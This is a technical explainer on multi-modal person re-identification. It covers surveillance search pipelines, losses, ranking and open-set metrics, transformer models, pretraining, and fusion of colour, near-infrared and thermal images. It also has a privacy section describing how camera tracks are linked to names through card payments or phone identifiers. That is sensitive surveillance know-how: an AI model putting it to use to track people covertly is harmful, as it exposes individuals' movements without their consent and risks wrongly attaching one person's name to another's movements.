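# Multi-modal person re-identification with transformers, and what it means for privacy

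## The task of finding one person in many cameras

Person re-identification, or re-ID, is the computer vision task of finding images of the same person across different cameras or times, whether or not the person's name is known. Most research on it deals with surveillance video, where someone leaves one camera's view and later appears in another's. *Beyond Intra-modality* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of finding a lost child in a shopping mall and tracing a suspect through recordings, tasks that otherwise require hours of watching video.

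The user supplies an image, called the query. The system compares it with a stored set of images, called the gallery, and ranks the gallery images from most to least similar.

### One search from start to finish

Suppose a parent points out their lost child in footage from a mall entrance, and security staff want to find every other sighting from that afternoon. The cameras record whole scenes, so a detector, a program that finds people in a frame, first has to cut out a rectangle around each person. The later steps work only on these crops, so if the detector misses the child behind a pillar, they can't recover that sighting.

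Much of the literature sets this problem aside. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, explicitly assumes that an earlier model reliably supplies the crops. By contrast, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Person Re-identification in the Wild*, released raw video from six near-synchronised cameras and compared combinations of detectors and recognisers. They found that re-ID improved when the similarity score took the detector's confidence into account. Work that handles detection and re-ID together, such as *End-to-end Person Search Sequentially Trained on Aggregated Dataset* (2022), is called "person search".

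Next, a model turns each crop into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts the model so that images of the same person produce lists that are close together. In *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking*, Fauzan, Doan and colleagues (2026) took crops only 64 pixels wide and 128 high, enlarged them to twice that size, and used a model that produced 2,048 numbers for each. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything a human would recognise, such as hair colour, because images are compared by the distance between their lists.

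A common training rule, the triplet loss, takes three images at a time: an anchor *a*, another image *p* of the same person, and an image *n* of somebody else. With *d* for distance and *m* for a fixed margin, the penalty is

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m).

The loss drops to zero only when the stranger's image is at least *m* farther from the anchor than the second image of the same person is. Training repeats this over many triplets, usually alongside a second loss that trains the model to pick the right person out of everyone in the training set. The people in a later search are normally not in that set, but the model can still compare their images using the way of measuring distance it learned in training.

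The last step is to rank the gallery images by their similarity to the query. The system scales every embedding to length one and measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The gallery embeddings need to be computed only once. *In PRAISE of Attributes* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which researchers compute and store them in advance, then compare them with each image or text query. By the time anyone asks about the child, an operator who works this way has already processed everyone who walked past the cameras.

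### Linking a person and naming a person

This search produces a claim that eleven crops show the person in the query. Making that claim is called linking, and it does not require the person's name. Naming is the further step of saying who that person is.

In face recognition against a watch list, an operator enrols people of interest, typically under a name or a case number, and the system compares passing faces with that list. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) includes a test of this kind, based on the premise that most faces on CCTV belong to nobody on the list, so the right answer is usually "unknown". In re-ID, by contrast, the gallery is whoever passed the cameras, and the evidence is the whole figure, including clothes, build, a bag, and perhaps a face if one is visible.

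Re-identification (re-ID) is separate from identifying a person by name only as long as no sighting has a name. Re-ID produces a track, which is a set of sightings of one person with their times and places. Once one sighting is linked to a name, all the others in the track are too, including earlier ones. *Formalising Surveillance and Identity* (2014) describes the same step for cars. A number plate uniquely identifies a vehicle, and a database lookup then links the plate to the keeper's name and address.

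*Eavesdropping Whilst You're Shopping* (2018) explains that a phone searching for Wi-Fi broadcasts an identifier, and that a retailer who picks it up at the checkout can link it to the loyalty card being used there at that moment. A camera over the till allows the same link, with a body embedding in place of the phone's identifier. One card payment at 14:32 is then enough to attach a name to the shopper's route through the building. A scanned ticket would also work, as would a single frame in which the face is clear enough for face recognition.

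Tracking people by their bodies differs from tracking their phones over Wi-Fi in two ways. Phone makers responded to Wi-Fi tracking by having phones change their identifiers unpredictably, but people cannot change their build or walk in that way. A body match is also a judgement of similarity, so a wrong link can attach one customer's name to another customer's movements.

People disagree about where linking ends and identification begins. Queen Mary University of London says a commercial tracker that grew out of its research works without biometric identification "that would reveal a person's identity". According to the legal site datenrecht.ch's summary of European data protection guidance, a template that an operator stores to recognise a specific person is biometric data even if nobody knows the person's name.

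### Scoring a ranked list

Researchers judge a re-ID model by running queries whose right answers they already know. The best-known test, Market-1501, uses pictures from six cameras on a university campus. Fauzan and colleagues ran its 3,368 queries against 15,913 gallery images, 2,798 of which show none of the people in the queries.

The simplest score is Rank-1, the share of queries whose top-ranked gallery image shows the right person. The paper's model reached 94.3%. Rank-5 and Rank-10 count a query as a success if an image of the right person appears in the first five or ten results.

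Rank-1 ignores everything below first place, so it is a poor measure for staff who want every sighting of the child. Mean average precision (mAP) covers the whole list. For each query, average precision takes the fraction of results that are correct down to each correct image, then averages those fractions. If the gallery holds two correct images and the system ranks them first and fourth, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. If the second image were in 100th place instead, average precision would fall to 0.51, though Rank-1 would count a hit in both cases. Correct images in second and third place would miss on Rank-1 but still score 0.58. mAP is the mean over all queries, and the model above reached 86.2% on Market-1501.

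Because the task is to match people across cameras, the evaluation leaves out gallery images of the query's person taken by the query's own camera. Other people's images from that camera stay in. Fauzan and colleagues point out that this leaks information, since no correct match ever comes from the query's own camera. A program that lowered the score of every image from that camera gained 2.19 points of mAP without learning anything about people.

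Place and time also help to link images of the same person. Somebody who leaves one camera's view tends to appear at a neighbouring camera after a plausible delay. Fauzan and colleagues measured how much more often each combination of camera pair and time gap occurs among true matches than among all pairs of images, and added the logarithm of that ratio to the similarity score. Together with the same-camera penalty, this raised mAP by 5.62 points. When they shuffled the time stamps used to build the table of ratios, the gain beyond the penalty vanished, so about 3.43 points came from knowing when people were at each camera. The correction fixed a wrong first match for 4.2% of queries and introduced one for 0.1%. This is one data set, and most of the benefit went to queries whose true matches came from the same stretch of video, so the method would probably help less in a search across days.

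### Searching for someone who may not be there

Rank-1 and mAP both assume closed-set search, in which the person is somewhere in the gallery. In *Open-set Person Re-identification*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2014) objected that this assumption is usually untrue in the search for a suspect in video, the case people cite to justify the research, because the suspect may never have passed those cameras. In open-set search, the system has to decide whether the person is present at all before it says which images are theirs. A ranking alone cannot determine whether the person is present, since some image always comes first. The operator therefore sets a threshold, and the system returns only images whose similarity reaches it.

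Two kinds of error follow. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, define them for faces, and re-ID researchers have taken the definitions over:

- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that still return at least one match at or above the threshold.
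- The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people present in the gallery that fail to return them, because the right image scores below the threshold or ranks too low for anyone to look at it.

A higher threshold lowers FPIR but raises FNIR, so neither figure means much alone. Papers therefore tend to report one at a fixed value of the other, such as "FNIR at 1% FPIR".

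The right threshold depends on how many results reviewers can check. An investigator with one photograph from a bank robbery can read through a long candidate list, and Grother and colleagues treat the threshold in such work as effectively zero. For a passport office with 10,000 applications a day and enough staff to review ten cases an hour, they suggest a false positive identification rate of 0.024, which means about 240 false alarms a day if every applicant is new to the system. Live surveillance against a watch list is harder still because it involves a very large number of searches, few of the people searched are on the list, and reviewers are scarce.

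False alarms also become more likely as the gallery grows. If a comparison between two different people passes the threshold with probability *f*, a search through *N* gallery entries produces a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* while that is small. An error rate of one in a million per comparison gives about 1% per search with 10,000 entries and 9.5% with 100,000. The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, which fifty crops of the same passer-by are not, so it is more useful for showing the trend than for predicting the actual rate. An operator also can't reuse a threshold from another deployment. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) explains that the best threshold for faces depends on the matching software, the conditions and the population, so each deployment has to determine its own.

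*Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues, 2026) shows how much closed-set and open-set results can differ. On one of its tests, LTCC, which includes people who change clothes between sightings, a body-matching model that started from CLIP, a network trained on paired images and captions, put the right person first for 76.7% of queries. At 1% FPIR, it missed 42.0% of the people who were in the gallery. Another model with nearly the same Rank-1 score, 74.8%, missed 66.2%. The exact miss rates are uncertain. Each trial treated only a fifth of the 75 people as absent, which left roughly a hundred queries for setting the 1% threshold, and the miss rates varied by seven to ten points between trials. Even so, a Rank-1 score in the seventies clearly did not predict how well a model would do once some of the people were missing from the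 gallery.

### When one colour image is not enough

Darkness, distance and hidden faces also make people hard to match, as changes of clothes do. At night an ordinary colour (RGB) camera records little, while a near-infrared (NIR) camera with its own lamp still captures an outline and some texture. A thermal (TIR) camera picks up body heat, which also helps where headlights or low sun wash out the colour picture. Distance blurs faces, and *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes a US intelligence research programme, BRIAR, that aims to recognise people from more than 300 metres away, through turbulent air or from above. Recognition then has to rely partly on body shape and gait (the way a person walks), as it does when a mask or a turned head hides the face. Gait requires a usable video sequence, however, and a face is excellent evidence when the camera captures it. Yao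 and colleagues found that one face model had a Rank-1 of 94.0% on one set of clothes-changing videos and 18.5% on LTCC. When there is no picture to start from, the query has to be a witness's description or an artist's sketch. Each of these kinds of input is a modality, and matching between modalities is much harder than matching colour to colour. Wang and colleagues reported that the best Rank-1 at the end of 2019 was 96.1% on Market-1501 and 28.9% on the main test that matches infrared to colour.

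### From hand-made features to transformers

The pipeline has kept the same basic steps for well over a decade. According to *Evolution of ReID* (2025), re-ID methods differ mainly in how they obtain the embedding. In early systems, researchers chose what to measure, such as colour and texture, and the software learned only how much weight to give each measurement. From about 2014, convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters over an image, also learned what to measure, helped by larger image collections such as Market-1501. Vision transformers came next. They cut the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. According to *Transformer for Object Re-Identification* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2024), they have led on MSMT17, a larger test with fifteen cameras, since 2021. Convolutional networks are still useful, and the 94.3% that Fauzan and colleagues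 reached on Market-1501 came from one. Transformers have an advantage for work across several modalities because they treat their input as a sequence of pieces, which can come from a colour image, an infrared image or a sentence.

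## How a transformer turns a picture of a person into a vector

*TransReID* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first re-ID model to use a transformer without a convolutional network. Later models keep most of its parts. *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (November 2026) still starts from the same kind of network, a twelve-layer Vision Transformer (ViT), and adds a term to the loss.

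### Cutting the picture into tokens

The first step is to resize the crop to 256 pixels high and 128 wide and cut it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A linear projection, which multiplies these values by a learned matrix, turns them into a token, the vector that represents the patch from then on. In ViT-Base, the size He and colleagues mostly used, a token also has 768 numbers.

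Patches can overlap. If the cutting window has side *P* and moves *S* pixels at a time, an image *H* pixels high and *W* wide gives

N = ⌊(H + S − P)/S⌋ × ⌊(W + S − P)/S⌋

patches, where the brackets mean rounding down. A step of 16 pixels gives 16 × 8 = 128 patches with no overlap. With a step of 12, neighbouring patches share a strip four pixels wide, and there are 21 × 10 = 210 of them. A transformer compares every token with every other, so the number of pairs grows from 128² = 16,384 to 210² = 44,100, or about 2.7 times. Much of the remaining computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, and the measured running time rose by 57%. In return, mAP on MSMT17, the larger of the two standard tests, went from 61.0% to 64.4%.

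The model then adds two things that do not come from the picture. The first is the class token, an extra token at the front of the sequence that collects information from the patches. It starts with the same learned values for every image. The second is a set of position embeddings, one learned vector for each place in the sequence, which the model adds to the token at that place. Attention by itself ignores order, so without these embeddings a dark patch at foot level and a dark patch at head level would be interchangeable. When He and colleagues removed the position embeddings, mAP on MSMT17 fell from 61.0% to 22.4%.

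### Attention

Each layer of the transformer updates all the tokens at once. It multiplies every token by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. (This query has nothing to do with the query image of a search.) With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*, and *d* for the length of a key, the operation is

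Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

The product QKᵀ holds one score for each pair of tokens, and the score is high when one token's query points the same way as the other's key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. If a token has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three patches, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the token's new content is the weighted average of the three patches' values. This lets a patch showing a shoulder strap draw on a patch showing the bag at the hip, however far apart they are in the picture.

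Each layer of ViT-Base runs twelve of these operations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and then passes every token through a small network. The class token can receive information from every patch in each of the twelve layers, and its 768 numbers after the last layer are the embedding.

He and colleagues expected this to beat a convolutional network for two reasons. A convolutional network's filters are small, so it tends to concentrate on one continuous region of the body. It also loses detail as it shrinks the picture from stage to stage. In one of the paper's illustrations, two similarly dressed people differ by a backpack, which is visible in the transformer's internal maps but not in the convolutional network's. The illustration shows what could happen, but the benchmark scores are a better guide to how much it matters.

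### What the two losses reward

Training adjusts all these matrices with two losses. For the identity loss, a classifier holds one learned vector *w* for each person in the training set, and the probability it gives to the right person *y* for an embedding *f* is

p(y) = exp(w_y · f) / Σ_j exp(w_j · f).

The penalty is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model assigns to the right person. It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. The classifier isn't needed after training.

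The second loss is the triplet loss, but He and colleagues replaced its fixed margin with a soft one:

L = log[1 + exp(‖f_a − f_p‖² − ‖f_a − f_n‖²)],

with *a*, *p* and *n* standing for the same three images as before. Take embeddings with only two numbers. The anchor is at (0, 0), the same person at (1, 0) and the stranger at (1, 1). The squared distances are 1 and 2, so the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31. If training pushes the stranger out to (2, 1), the second squared distance becomes 5 and the loss falls to 0.02. If the stranger had been at (1, 0) and the same person at (1, 1), the loss would have been 1.31. With a soft margin the penalty never quite reaches zero, so even well-separated triplets keep a slight pull on the model. The soft version scored 0.7 points of mAP more on MSMT17 than the usual one.

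Each training batch has 64 images, four of each of 16 people, so that it always contains triplets. The images are randomly flipped, cropped and partly blanked out, which makes the model less likely to rely on a single cue such as a logo.

### Shuffled patches and the camera's number

TransReID adds two modules to this basic design. The first, the jigsaw patch module, is meant for people who are partly hidden. Convolutional models often handled such cases by dividing the body into horizontal stripes and computing a separate vector for each, but in a transformer, stripes would confine each group of tokens to one region. The module therefore adds a second branch at the last layer. This branch moves the first five patch tokens to the end of the sequence, shuffles the sequence and divides it into four groups, so that each group holds patches from all over the body. Each group passes through a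 shared layer together with the class token and produces its own vector, which both losses train. Joining these four vectors to the main embedding gives a list of 3,840 numbers.

The module raised mAP on MSMT17 from 61.0% to 63.6%. Most of that gain evidently came from training a second branch, and little came from shuffling the patches. A second branch that kept all the patches in one group reached 62.9%, and one that used four groups without shuffling reached 63.1%. An operator could drop the four extra vectors at search time, since the main embedding alone scored 63.5%.

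Later models replaced fixed groups with learned parts. *DiP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) added a dozen extra tokens, each of which can represent any feature that helps tell people apart, including hats and bags. *FM-ReID* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made five learned queries compete for patches, so that they are less likely to all select the same conspicuous one.

The other module, the side information embedding, gives the model the number of the camera that took the picture. Each camera has its own learned vector, which the model multiplies by a fixed weight and adds to every token of an image from that camera, so that it can correct for the camera's colours, angle and background. On MSMT17, this raised mAP by 1.4 points but Rank-1 by only 0.1. The first pure transformer for re-ID thus already combined a non-visual cue with the image. The method is limited because a camera that was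 not in the training data has no learned vector. *DRFormer* (Shu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) still adds the same kind of camera vector to one of its tokens.

### The results of 2021

With both modules, along with overlapping patches and taller input images, TransReID reached 69.4% mAP and 86.2% Rank-1 on MSMT17. The best convolutional model in He and colleagues' comparison reached 60.8% mAP. On Market-1501, where scores were already high, TransReID led by less than one point, 89.5% to 88.6%.

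These totals combine the effects of the network and the modules, so He and colleagues also compared plain networks trained for re-ID without the modules. ResNet-50, the convolutional network that most re-ID papers then used, reached 51.3% mAP on MSMT17. The plain ViT-Base reached 61.0% and took 1.79 times as long to run. ResNet-152, which has more layers, reached only 55.6% and took 1.96 times as long as ResNet-50. But ResNeSt-50, a newer convolutional network, reached 61.2% in 1.86 times the running time of ResNet-50, so much of the transformer's advantage in 2021 was over an older convolutional design. ResNeSt does have a form of attention, which weights groups of filters, but it does not compare every patch with every other.

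### What replaced ImageNet

All these networks were first trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of objects and animals, and then fine-tuned on re-ID data. This first stage, called pretraining, is needed because re-ID data sets are too small to train a large transformer from scratch (MSMT17 has 126,441 images). *Self-Supervised Pre-Training for Transformer-Based Person Re-Identification* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why ImageNet is poorly suited to this purpose. ImageNet's pictures look very different from surveillance crops, and its labels name categories rather than individuals. A model that learns to label every dog "dog" learns to ignore what distinguishes one dog from another, which is the kind of detail re-ID needs.

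One replacement is unlabelled pictures of pedestrians. *Unsupervised Pre-training for Person Re-identification* (2020) released LUPerson, a set of about four million such pictures from web videos. Labelling them by identity would be very expensive, so the training is self-supervised, meaning that the model learns from a task that the pictures themselves provide. In the method DINO, two copies of a network see differently cropped and recoloured versions of one picture, and one copy, the student, learns to reproduce the output of the other, the teacher. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, which stops both from settling on the same output for every picture. Hu and Wang (2024), in *PersonViT*, combined this kind of learning with masked image modelling, in which the model fills in hidden patches of a picture.

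The other replacement is CLIP, which learned from about 400 million captioned images. Its loss falls as the model gets better at matching each image in a batch to its caption and each caption to its image. Captions mention things like jackets, colours and bags, so the embeddings come to reflect them. Re-ID pictures have no captions, so CLIP-ReID (2023) learns a few artificial words for each person in the training set and uses them as that person's description while fine-tuning the image network.

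CLIP cannot do the task without that fine-tuning. Balasubramanian tested three sizes of the pretrained model, and all scored below 1% mAP on both Market-1501 and MSMT17. Pretraining does provide a good starting point. In *Not All Starting Points Are Equal*, Metz, Hill and O'Toole (2025) fine-tuned 18 pretrained models with a deliberately low learning rate and found that the weights typically moved by only a few hundredths of their original spread. Yet when they froze the weights and trained only a classifier on top, Rank-1 on their hardest test was less than half of what full fine-tuning achieved. Small changes throughout the network were evidently both necessary and enough to turn a general model into a re-ID model.

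Some recent models combine the two sources. CLASP, the model in *CLIP-Guided Adaptable Self-Supervised Learning for Human-Centric Visual Tasks* (2026), learns from LUPerson with DINO and from labels that CLIP assigns automatically for body parts and for attributes such as gender, hairstyle and age. In a small-scale trial, adding these labels lowered mAP on MSMT17 from 62.7% to 60.5%, and the score recovered only after the researchers gave the network separate pathways for the different tasks. DRFormer runs two networks on the same crop, CLIP and DINOv2 (a later DINO model trained on general pictures), and passes information between their tokens. On Market-1501, CLIP alone reached 86.4% mAP, concatenating the two outputs gave 89.5%, and the complete model reached 92.9%.

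### The best scores in 2025 and 2026

The table compares the strongest recent models with some earlier ones. The scores for UP-ReID, PersonMAE and CLASP come from the CLASP paper, and the CLIP-ReID score comes from Shu and colleagues. UP-ReID is the only convolutional network in the table.

| Model | Pretraining | Market-1501, mAP / Rank-1 | MSMT17, mAP / Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransReID | ImageNet labels | 89.5 / 95.2 | 69.4 / 86.2 |
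| UP-ReID | Unlabelled pedestrians | 91.1 / 97.1 | 63.3 / 84.3 |
| CLIP-ReID | CLIP | 89.6 / 95.5 | 73.4 / 88.7 |
| PersonMAE | Unlabelled pedestrians | 93.6 / 97.1 | 79.8 / 91.4 |
| CLASP (January 2026) | Unlabelled pedestrians, labels from CLIP | 94.6 / 97.1 | 78.8 / 91.8 |
| DRFormer (February 2026) | DINOv2 and CLIP | 92.9 / 97.0 | 78.7 / 91.3 |
| FM-ReID (September 2026) | DINOv3 | 92.3 / 96.1 | 79.8 / 91.3 |

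CLASP has the highest mAP on Market-1501 and the highest Rank-1 on MSMT17. FM-ReID and the older PersonMAE tie for the highest mAP on MSMT17. Neither PersonMAE nor CLASP appears in FM-ReID's own comparison. Differences of a point or less among the top models mean little, because the papers differ in image size, the amount of pretraining data, and whether the model is given the camera's number. FM-ReID's mAP on MSMT17 ranged from 79.5% to 80.0% when its developers tried different numbers of learned queries, from five upwards.

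Scores on Market-1501 have little room left to improve. A Rank-1 of 97.1% means about 98 wrong first answers over its 3,368 queries, compared with about 162 for TransReID. MSMT17 still separates models better, but its leading scores are also close together. All these figures come from models fine-tuned and tested on the same set of cameras, and accuracy is much lower on unfamiliar cameras.

### Attention or pretraining?

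The transformers that lead on MSMT17 use attention, but they also had better pretraining than the older models. Measuring how much each contributes to the lead requires an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed.

Luo and colleagues came closest. They gave ResNet-50 and ViT-Small, a transformer that runs about as fast, several kinds of pretraining and then fine-tuned both for re-ID. These are the mAP scores on MSMT17:

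| Pretraining | ResNet-50 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| LUPerson, best self-supervised method for each network | 53.3 | 64.2 |

When both models were pretrained on ImageNet labels, the transformer scored 1.3 points higher than the model without attention on MSMT17 but 1.7 points lower on Market-1501. When both were pretrained on pedestrian pictures, the transformer led by 10.9 points on MSMT17. Nearly all of the gain came from combining attention with pretraining on pedestrian pictures.

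The content of the pretraining pictures mattered more than their number. ViT-Small scored 54.8% after DINO training on ImageNet and 62.3% after the same training on an equally large sample of LUPerson. Using all of LUPerson, roughly three times as many pictures, added another 1.9 points. The pretraining method also mattered a great deal, but only for the transformer. ResNet-50 stayed between 51.9% and 53.3% whatever its pretraining, while ViT-Small fell to 27.8% with the method that worked best for ResNet-50. This may be because a convolutional network has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, while a transformer has to learn most such regularities, so good pretraining helps it more and bad pretraining hurts it more.

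The same pattern was stronger when the fine-tuning used no identity labels. After pretraining on ImageNet with labels, ResNet-50 reached 33.1% on MSMT17 and ViT-Small reached 13.5%. After pretraining on LUPerson, ViT-Small reached 38.4% and ResNet-50 reached 31.4%.

Metz and colleagues varied the pretraining across 18 models, all of them transformers. After identical fine-tuning, a ViT-Large that started from CLIP beat one that started from ImageNet labels by 20 points of Rank-1 on one test and 19 on another. The smaller ViT-Base with CLIP weights also beat the ViT-Large with ImageNet weights, by six and eight points. These tests involved changes of clothes, so the margins might not carry over to MSMT17, but results on that dataset show a similar jump. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and used only its class token. It scored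 76.1% mAP on MSMT17, while the plain ViT-Base of He and colleagues, with the same patch size, scored 61.0%. The training recipes also differ, so the starting weights may not account for all fifteen points. By comparison, the new components of FM-ReID added 3.6 points.

Network size also matters when the pretraining is the same. On MSMT17, CLASP's smallest network scored 68.1%, its middle one 77.2% and its largest 78.8%.

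There is some evidence that convolutional networks could have gained more than ResNet-50 did in Luo and colleagues' test. *Generalizable Re-Identification from Videos with Cycle Association* (2022) found that pretraining on LUPerson significantly improved MGN, a convolutional re-ID model with separate branches for parts of the body. UP-ReID, a ResNet-50 pretrained on pedestrians, matches CLASP's Rank-1 of 97.1% on Market-1501, but its mAP on MSMT17 is 15.5 points lower. In the baselines Li and colleagues reprint for recognising individual animals, the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt ranked the right animal first in 81.1% of cases, compared with 78.3% for a plain ViT-Base.

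CLASP weakens the original argument for attention. It has the best mAP on Market-1501, yet its network is a Swin transformer, which computes attention within small windows and progressively merges patches. These operations are similar to the two features of convolutional networks that He and colleagues criticized.

The evidence therefore does not show that attention, rather than pretraining or data, explains the gain. Pretraining made the larger measured difference, but the transformer benefited from it much more than ResNet-50 did. It is unclear how a modern convolutional network would compare, because none of these studies pretrained one on the scale of CLIP or DINOv3 and then fine-tuned it for person re-ID. Ye and colleagues note that researchers had stopped studying convolutional methods for ordinary image re-ID, so part of the transformers' lead since 2021 may reflect a lack of competition.

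## Fusing visible, near-infrared and thermal images

A transformer turns colour, near-infrared and thermal images into tokens of the same size, so one model can combine all three. Fusion means combining several modalities into one embedding or matching score. Ideally, the system has all three images of each person, taken at the same time, in both the query and the gallery. Matching an infrared query to a colour gallery is a separate task.

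### What each sensor records and loses

Only an ordinary colour (RGB) camera records the colours of clothes, but it needs light. Near-infrared (NIR) and thermal (TIR) cameras work in the dark, but strong glare hides detail in near-infrared pictures. Thermal pictures make a person stand out from the background, and according to *TOP-ReID* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), glasses and backpacks stay visible. However, thermal pictures contain little texture or pattern (*Color Space Learning for Cross-Color Person Re-Identification*, 2024), so a striped shirt and a plain one may look the same.

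Nearly all research on fusing visible, near-infrared and thermal images uses one data set, RGBNT201, which Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2021) released with *Robust Multi-Modality Person Re-identification*. *Dynamic Enhancement Network for Partial Multi-modality Person Re-identification* (2023) describes the data collection. At each of four places on a campus, three cameras, one for each kind of light, filmed the same people simultaneously. The data set contains 4,787 aligned sets of three images showing 201 people, some of them at night, in strong light or in fog. Researchers train models on 141 of these people, tune them on another 30 and test them on the last 30. In the test, every image set serves both as a query and as part of the gallery.

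The best sensor varies from test to test. On RGBNT201, Wang and colleagues trained a ViT on each sensor alone and got an mAP of 33.4% for thermal, 29.0% for colour and 18.7% for near-infrared. With a smaller transformer, colour scored higher than thermal, at 33.3% to 27.1%. *OSLA* (2026) tested a single model trained on all three sensors and reported a Rank-1 of 46.4% for colour, 35.1% for near-infrared and 22.7% for thermal.

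Aligned visible, near-infrared and thermal images are also hard to get outside research. *Color Space Learning for Cross-Color Person Re-Identification* used surveillance cameras that, like most, switch to near-infrared when the light fades, so they never capture colour and near-infrared images at the same time. Researchers have therefore made a larger data set artificially. *ICPL-ReID* (2025) describes a set of 1,501 people in which software generated the thermal images from colour photographs, grey versions of the photographs replaced near-infrared images, and the colour images were darkened by 60%. The generated thermal images contain no measurement of heat, so the set can't show how much a real thermal camera would help.

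### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, each sensor has its own embedding, and the system joins only the finished embeddings or their scores. The two come to the same thing if every embedding has length one. Placing the three embeddings end to end and taking the cosine then gives

s = (s_RGB + s_NIR + s_TIR) / 3,

which is the average of the three separate similarities. A gallery image with similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 gets a score of 0.5.

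In early fusion, the model combines the inputs before computing an embedding for each one. The strictest version stacks the raw images. Most recent models process each image separately almost to the end, then combine information across the sensors' tokens before forming the final embedding. This allows a model to learn, for example, that a dark shape in the colour image and a cool patch at the same place in the thermal image are the same bag.

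Even in late fusion, how the branches are trained affects the results. The losses can apply to each branch separately or to the joined embedding. Wang and colleagues tried both on RGBNT201 with no exchange of information between the sensors, and mAP was 55.9% with separate losses and 62.9% with joint ones. On RGBNT100, a similar data set of vehicles, separate losses did better, with an mAP of 75.2% compared with 71.6% for joint losses.

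*UniCat* (2023) offers an explanation it calls "modality laziness". If one sensor is already enough to identify the training examples, a joint loss does little to improve the features from the other sensors, so they stay weak. This is harmful when all the sensors are good. It may be useful on RGBNT201, where some images are very noisy, because a branch trained to identify people from poor images alone would tend to memorise the training set.

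### TOP-ReID: three rounds of cross-attention

TOP-ReID runs three separate ViTs, one for each sensor. Each ViT produces a class token and a set of patch tokens. The class tokens then pass from sensor to sensor, collecting information from each sensor's patch tokens.

They do this through cross-attention, in which the queries come from one input and the keys and values from another. In the first round, the colour image's class token *c* supplies the query and the near-infrared patches *P* supply the rest:

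c′ = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V, with q = cW_Q, K = PW_K and V = PW_V.

As in ordinary attention, the output is a weighted average of the values, here those of the near-infrared patches. The same thing happens for all three class tokens at once, in this order:

| Class token from | Round 1: patches from | Round 2: patches from | Round 3: patches from |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | NIR | TIR | RGB |
| NIR | TIR | RGB | NIR |
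| TIR | RGB | NIR | TIR |

After the first round, the colour stream's class token carries detail from the near-infrared image, which affects which thermal patches it draws on in the second. In the third round, it returns to its own colour patches with a query influenced by data from the other two sensors. The model joins the three final class tokens into an embedding of 3 × 768 = 2,304 numbers. mAP rose from 62.9% without any exchange to 65.1% after one round, 66.5% after two and 67.8% after all three.

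TOP-ReID also learns to fill in for a missing sensor. During training, a small transformer block takes all the tokens of one sensor and predicts the tokens of another. For colour to near-infrared, with *M* patches and one class token, the loss is

L = 1/(M + 1) × Σ_i ‖F̂_i − F_i‖²,

where F̂_i is a predicted token and F_i the real one. The model learns this in all six directions. If the colour camera fails during a search, the near-infrared tokens and the thermal tokens each yield a prediction of the colour tokens. The system averages the two predictions and runs the three rounds as usual. These substitute tokens contain no new observation of the person. They reflect which colour features tended to accompany such infrared features in the training set.

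The prediction task helped even when all three sensors worked, raising mAP from 67.8% to 72.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the task pulling the three sensors' features closer together. But mAP reached only 68.9% when the loss used absolute instead of squared differences.

### FUSE: both other sensors at once

*FUSE* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, uses a single ViT for all three sensors. Qi and colleagues report that it has 59.3 million parameters, compared with 278.2 million for TOP-ReID.

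Before the sensors exchange anything, FUSE splits each one's features by frequency. The patch tokens form a grid, and a Fourier transform rewrites this grid as a sum of waves. Slow waves describe the silhouette and the overall brightness, and fast ones describe edges and fine texture. In the transformed grid, a wave's distance from the centre shows how fast it is. FUSE divides this distance, up to a maximum radius, into three bands whose widths are

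[r_L, r_M, r_H] = softmax(θ_L, θ_M, θ_H),

with the three θ values learned in training. If they are equal, each band gets a third of the radius. The model applies a different kind of filter to each band, adds the results, transforms them back and adds them to the original features. Qi and colleagues' reason for this is that networks rely too much on slow waves, in which the three sensors look much alike, and neglect the finer structure in which they differ.

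The exchange itself takes a single step. For the colour image it is

F_RGB = softmax(Q_RGB [K_NIR ; K_TIR]ᵀ / √d) [V_NIR ; V_TIR],

where the semicolon means that the near-infrared and thermal tokens stand in one list. Every colour patch supplies a query and can draw on all the patches of both other sensors. The near-infrared and thermal images do the same.

The two formulas treat a ruined picture differently. In TOP-ReID's first round, the weights add up to one over the near-infrared patches alone, so the colour stream's class token has to take its information from that picture even if glare has wiped it out. In FUSE, the weights add up to one over both other sensors together, so nearly all the weight can go to the thermal patches instead. However, FUSE needs more comparisons. With 128 patches per picture, it compares 3 × 128 × 256 = 98,304 pairs of tokens, while TOP-ReID's nine class-token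 steps compare 9 × 128 = 1,152. *TRIM-ReID* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of comparisons by removing near-duplicate tokens from each picture before the exchange.

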